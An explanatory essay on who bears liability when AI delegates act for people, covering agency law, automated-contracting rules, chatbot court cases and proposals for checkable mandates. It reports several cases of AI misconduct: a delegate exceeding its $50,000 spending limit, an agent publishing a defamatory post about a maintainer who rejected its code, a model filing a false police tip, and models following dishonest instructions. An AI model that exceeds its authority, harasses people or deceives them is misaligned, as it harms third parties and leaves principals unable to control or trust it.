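A company that tests and improves its reviewers will still miss some wrong statements, and someone has to bear the loss. Suppose Maria is on a flight while her delegate meets a supplier of translation services. Her mandate lets it agree to pay up to $50,000 for the year. The supplier asks for $60,000, and the delegate accepts. Maria receives the transcript that evening but doesn't reply, and a week later the translators start work. Her company faces a bill for $10,000 more than she authorised.

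### Whether the price is binding

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than most people do. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that legal agency requires two people to consent, one to be represented and the other to act under that person's control. Software such as Maria's delegate can't consent. Penalties don't deter it either, because it has no money to lose and doesn't fear lawsuits. Lawyers therefore tend to treat a delegate as a tool and attribute what it does to whoever uses it. In *Artificial acceptance*, the UK law firm Cripps takes the view that a company that deploys an AI system for a task that involves accepting terms is bound by the terms the system accepts.

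In the United States, the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under the Act, computer systems can form a contract for the people who use them even if nobody knew about or reviewed what the systems did.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, includes a similar rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws. Under the model law, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract just because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests identifying that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action.

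These factors point to Maria's company at least as much as to Maria. The guide also leaves ordinary agency law in place for people who use a system on someone else's behalf, as Maria does at work. So the company probably owes the $60,000 if the supplier had reason to think someone in Maria's job could spend that much.

It doesn't help the company that nobody there intended to pay $60,000. The law firm Jones Walker points out that contract law holds people to the objective meaning of their words, so courts have never needed to know what anyone was thinking.

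Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, as Heaton reports in *You can't blame the AI* (2026). They want to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming faulty software. But calling the AI an agent could have the opposite effect, because a company can sometimes disown the actions of a human agent who exceeded their authority. It couldn't use that defense if the AI were considered a tool, like a typewriter.

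A Chinese court also started from the premise that software is not a person, but reached a different result. A chatbot gave a man named Liang false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI can't make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the promise wasn't a binding offer, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. This was a first-instance ruling, and the chatbot had made a strange promise in passing. Maria's delegate was at the meeting to discuss a price, so her company would find it harder to argue that the supplier shouldn't have taken the delegate seriously.

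### What the supplier may assume

If Maria had sent a human assistant, the result would depend on two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what she allowed the assistant to do and what the assistant could reasonably believe she had allowed. Desai and Riedl give the example of someone who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a distant office by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier, even though another service would charge $75. Similarly, "find us translators by Monday, it's urgent" would give an assistant more freedom than a limit of $50,000.

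**Apparent authority** is what the supplier could reasonably believe the delegate was allowed to do, because of something Maria or her company said or did. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this test to customer service chatbots. Under this test, Maria's private limit wouldn't protect the company if the company had introduced the delegate as her representative for the contract. The delegate's own claim to full authority wouldn't count for much, since the supplier's belief has to come from something the company did, but that includes giving the delegate Maria's name, face and place in the meeting.

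According to Desai and Riedl, the law protects the supplier because principals would otherwise keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the rest. Nobody would then be willing to deal with an agent.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* recounts. The airline's actual policy required passengers to apply before the flight. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal member disagreed, writing that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises*.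 Moffatt also didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the site, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes.

The tribunal in *Moffatt* found that the airline had carelessly misinformed a customer, which is a different claim from breach of contract. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot's promises are binding, though it is often read that way, and other courts don't have to follow it. It would more directly help someone who relied on a false statement by Maria's delegate, such as "Maria has already booked the budget for this", than a supplier who wants to enforce a price.

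A German court also rejected the argument that people can check for themselves. Google's AI search summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did so. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable, treating the summaries as the company's own statements, Heaton reports. Google had argued that users generally know not to trust AI blindly, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). If other courts follow the Munich court's reasoning, a notice that "this assistant may make mistakes" will do little to protect a principal.

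Many disputes never reach a court. After CBC News covered the story, a BMW dealer in Toronto honoured a price that its AI system had negotiated, which was about $7,000 better for the customer than the price the dealer later wanted (Tarantas News, *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*). A warranty company's chatbot accepted a customer's request for a $3,000 payout, and the customer believes the company has to honour it (KSL, *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*). Companies that pay may be protecting their reputations, so these cases aren't good evidence of what the law requires.

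Under an optional article in UNCITRAL's model law, the supplier can't rely on a delegate's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or had good reason to know, that the company didn't expect it. Both conditions would probably hold if the delegate had agreed to pay $6 million for $60,000 worth of translation. Neither holds at $60,000, because a company can foresee that a delegate might overspend by a fifth, and the supplier has no reason to suspect the overspending.

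The US Act also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. Suppose the supplier's salesman types $6,000 instead of $60,000 into a chat with Maria's delegate, and it accepts at once without showing him the figure again. He may be able to cancel. Maria can't use this rule when her own side's system makes the mistake.

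The simplest protection is to tell the supplier beforehand what the delegate is allowed to do. If Maria writes, "My assistant can discuss prices, but I confirm every order by email," the supplier can hardly claim to have believed the delegate could close the deal. The notice works even if the delegate later ignores its mandate.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Suppose the supplier did know that Maria confirms every order, so her company wasn't bound to the $60,000 when the meeting ended. It could still become bound through **ratification**, the later acceptance of something done without authority. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, allows ratification by conduct as well as words. Silence can be enough if a reasonable person who objected would have spoken up.

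Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, so an unopened transcript is weak evidence that Maria accepted the price. But someone who accepts knowing that they lack the facts may have taken on the risk of whatever they didn't read. So a principal who clicks "approve" on an unread summary could be worse off than one who never opens it.

| What Maria does after the meeting | Does it look like ratification? |
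|---|---|
| Never opens the transcript | Probably not, since she doesn't know the price |
| Reads it and says nothing while the translators work | Perhaps, and more so each week |
| Reads it and uses the translations | Probably |
| Tells the supplier she approves, without reading it | Probably, since she chose not to find out |
| Promptly offers the supplier $50,000 instead | No. She can't accept only part of the deal, so this is a new offer |

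Courts don't always treat silence as consent. The law firm Afik & Co. (2026) describes a customer who agreed terms with a telecommunications company by text message. The company then emailed him a summary that included extra charges, and he didn't reply. The court ordered the company to compensate him, because the company couldn't change a contract by relying on his silence. No AI was involved, and the customer already had a contract, but the case suggests that a supplier who emails Maria a summary of the meeting may be wrong to assume she agrees with it just because she doesn't reply.

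Ratification developed for human agents and assumes that someone purported to act as an agent, so it must be stretched somewhat to cover software. It may also matter less for AI delegates. If a court attributes the delegate's acts to the company from the start, there is nothing left to ratify, and Maria's objection the next morning comes too late to give her an automatic right to cancel the deal.

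She should still object quickly and directly to the supplier. The supplier won't learn of her objection if she only corrects the delegate's memory or marks the remark as wrong on a review screen. If she writes before the translators start work, the supplier will have lost little and may agree to cancel.

### Blaming the software or its maker

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI delegate can't argue that the delegate caused the harm autonomously. The same rule applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't decide whether the developer or the user should pay.

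Maria's company might be able to recover the $10,000 from the vendor that sold it the delegate. UNCITRAL's rules on attribution don't affect such a claim. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing law on agency, product liability and contracts, along with specific statutes. For a business customer, the contract with the vendor will often be decisive. Desai and Riedl expect vendors' terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do.

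Even without a disclaimer, it can be hard to show who is at fault for a bad sentence. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the application's developer and the user all shape what an agent does. If the delegate failed to follow the $50,000 limit, perhaps the model handled long conversations badly, the developer's software removed the limit, or Maria wrote it ambiguously.

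Vendors can sometimes be legal agents because they are companies rather than programs. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued a firm whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California let them pursue the argument that Workday was the employers' agent. Much depends on the meaning of "agent", which anti-discrimination law doesn't define, as Chang discusses in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). Workday was still contesting other parts of the case in March 2026. The argument probably wouldn't apply to a vendor that only supplies Maria's meeting software, but it might apply to one that screens candidates on an employer's behalf.

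A principal also can't authorise everything an agent might do. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity from logging in to its users' Amazon accounts. The court found that the users' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's, PYMNTS reports. Perplexity's appeal is pending. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think people should normally be able to use a service through an agent if they could use it themselves. In return, agents would have to disclose their purpose and who authorised them.

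### A mandate that software can check

Much of the trouble over the $60,000 arose because the supplier couldn't see Maria's limit and nothing enforced it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose fixing both problems with a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They point out that current technical standards can show that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

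AULA would work roughly like this for Maria's delegate:

1. Her company enters the delegate in a registry, which ties it to an identified person or company.
2. The company attaches a "smart legal instrument", a mandate in a form that software can read, and links it to the delegate cryptographically so that nobody can quietly replace it.
3. Whenever the delegate tries to act, software checks the action against the instrument and against the law in force at that moment.
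4. The company can revoke the delegate's authority, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a legal kill switch.

If the delegate tried to sign a $60,000 order, the order would fail the check because it exceeds the limit. The company would also have evidence of what it had authorised, which is more useful than arguing about what was in the delegate's prompt. This resembles the approval gates described earlier, but adds legal responsibility.

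It also has the same weakness with speech, because a program can check an order form more reliably than it can recognise a spoken commitment. Blycha and colleagues distinguish clauses that a program can apply mechanically from those that require it to judge meaning. Most of what a delegate says in a meeting needs clauses of the second kind.

In a negotiation, a supplier who could read the instrument would know that Maria will pay up to $50,000, and would ask for $50,000. The registry should therefore confirm only that a particular offer is authorised, and only after the delegate has made it.

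Blycha and colleagues claim that large organisations need some system of this kind to use AI agents responsibly, and that economic instability is likely without one. That is a strong claim, since they have not yet tested their design. They list several limits and open questions, including who would govern the registry, badly drafted instruments, participants outside the system, and the need for evidence that the design works. Participants outside the system may be the hardest problem, because people who don't want to answer for their agents have no reason to register them.

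### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, partly because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent searched through his past work and published a blog post that named him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice.

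The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Days later, nobody had claimed the agent, and he had no way to find out who was behind it.

Only the agent's operator could have reviewed the post before publication. He came forward anonymously in mid-February and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He usually sent the agent short messages, such as "Respond how you want." He had also given it a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The file's only real rule was not to be an "asshole", with a reminder not to leak private information.

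The operator apologised anonymously to Shambaugh, but he left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and didn't explain why. His anonymity limits his accountability, because Shambaugh has nobody to sue. Shambaugh believes the agent wrote the post without being told to, but he thinks this hardly matters because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way.

The operator is more to blame if he ordered the attack than if he failed to notice it. But the difference is much smaller after the first day, when the post was public and spreading, because he could have stopped the agent and taken the post down, and he did neither.

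The story also led to a second false statement, this time in Shambaugh's own name, when the technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute and quoted him saying things he had never said. The site withdrew the article, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reports, and admitted that AI had invented the quotations. A journalist or editor could have checked them against his blog in a few minutes. But here a known publisher took responsibility for the mistake, so Shambaugh could ask for a correction and get one.

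### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It indicated that it might have information about one of the killings, although it had none. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

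The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it doesn't seem to have misled any detective. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The police said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and that companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

No principal asked for this message, and the model didn't send it on behalf of any particular person. But a detective would have thought it came from a member of the public, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as posing as one. Anthropic could have required a person to approve every form before the model submitted it, or had the model practise on copies of web pages. The task was to act on pages chosen at random, so nobody had decided in advance that this page was suitable.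 The only check that worked was the police's spam filter.

Anthropic was clearly responsible for the tip, because it had made the model, chosen the task and run it. If a customer had run the same task, the customer and Anthropic could each have blamed the other. Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing the model's training. The 81-day delay is harder to excuse, because if a detective had followed the tip, the apology would have come long after the wasted work.

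### Vague goals make dishonesty easier

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun gave it attitudes rather than instructions, then said he hadn't asked for what it did. Nothing suggests he wanted an attack, but people who do want something improper may find this vagueness convenient.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher dice rolls, so anyone could earn extra by lying (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who left the reporting to a machine and only set its goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12% to 16% chose full honesty. Setting a goal let people profit from false reports without making one or explicitly asking for one.

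In further experiments, people wrote instructions for language models or for human assistants. They didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from the humans. But the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, which many of the human assistants refused. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance with these instructions but usually didn't eliminate it.

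The stakes in these experiments were small, and a false die roll hurts nobody in particular. People may be more careful when a colleague could find out. But the results are still relevant to Maria's mandate. If she only says "get the best price you can", the delegate might tell the supplier that a rival has offered $45,000 when no rival exists. She never asked for a lie, and she might be glad not to know about it.

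Principals' responsibility should not shrink as their instructions become vaguer, because they would then have a reason to write vague mandates and avoid reading transcripts. A company can reduce this temptation by requiring explicit limits, such as "never mention an offer we haven't received".

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Principals can also escape blame by putting a reviewer between themselves and the delegate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisations that built and run it.

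One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A reviewer who relies on a delegate's summary of a meeting is in a similar position, because the summary may describe what the delegate was supposed to say rather than what it said.

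The employee described earlier, who approves 2,000 messages a day for 50 managers, could easily become a crumple zone. If she approves the promise to pay $60,000, the log will show her name, the time and the word "approved", but not that she had never seen Maria's limit. Her employer could discipline her, announce that it has dealt with the human error and leave the workload as it is. The next person in the job would then miss about as many errors.

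She is unlikely to have to pay the supplier, since employers are generally liable to outsiders for what their employees do at work. If she is blamed, she is more likely to miss a promotion or lose her job. There are few public records of these penalties, so it is hard to know how often reviewers suffer them.

Reviewers are sometimes blamed fairly. The Delaware lawyer who signed a brief with invented citations, for example, could easily have checked them. Elish's idea applies to people with little control, so whether it fits a reviewer depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to catch the error. Legal tests of meaningful review have similar requirements. To judge its reviewers fairly, a company should record both each approval and what was on the reviewer's screen at the time.

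### Dividing the responsibility

Who pays the supplier is a separate question from who bears the loss afterwards. The supplier shouldn't have to investigate how Maria's company set up its software. If the supplier reasonably relied on the delegate, the company should pay and then work out what went wrong.

| What led to the $60,000 | Who should bear most of the blame |
|---|---|
| Maria told the delegate to "do whatever it takes" | Maria |
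| The company gave one reviewer 2,000 messages a day | The company |
| The vendor's software dropped the limit from a long conversation | The vendor |
| The reviewer saw the price beside the limit, with time to read both, and approved it | The reviewer |
| The supplier knew that Maria had to confirm every order | The supplier, which shouldn't be able to enforce the price |

Maria is best placed to know what she wants, so she should answer for her mandate and for ignoring warnings addressed to her. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for every sentence the delegate produces, particularly if her employer required her to use it. She also can't do much about a fault in the model.

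The employer usually deserves the largest share of the responsibility. It chooses the delegate, decides which statements need approval, sets the reviewers' workload and keeps the money the delegate saves. It can also address patterns of error that no single reviewer would notice. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If he is right, punishing reviewers for individual mistakes won't help much either, and the employer's decisions about where to use delegates matter more.

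The vendor should be responsible for what only it can fix, such as a limit that the software drops or an "ask first" setting that doesn't always work. This argument is stronger when the customer is an individual. A large company can negotiate its contract and test the product, while someone who buys a delegate to deal with their landlord has to accept the vendor's terms and will probably never see how the software handles their instructions. But if vendors had to pay for every bad bargain, they might sell only delegates that refuse to agree to anything.

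This way of sharing the loss works only if someone can identify the people involved. Maria's supplier knows which company to invoice, and the Philadelphia police know which company ran the test, but Shambaugh knew only the name of a GitHub account. Requiring agents to identify who authorised them would help people in his position more than dividing blame more finely, though platforms would have to enforce the rule against operators who prefer to stay anonymous.
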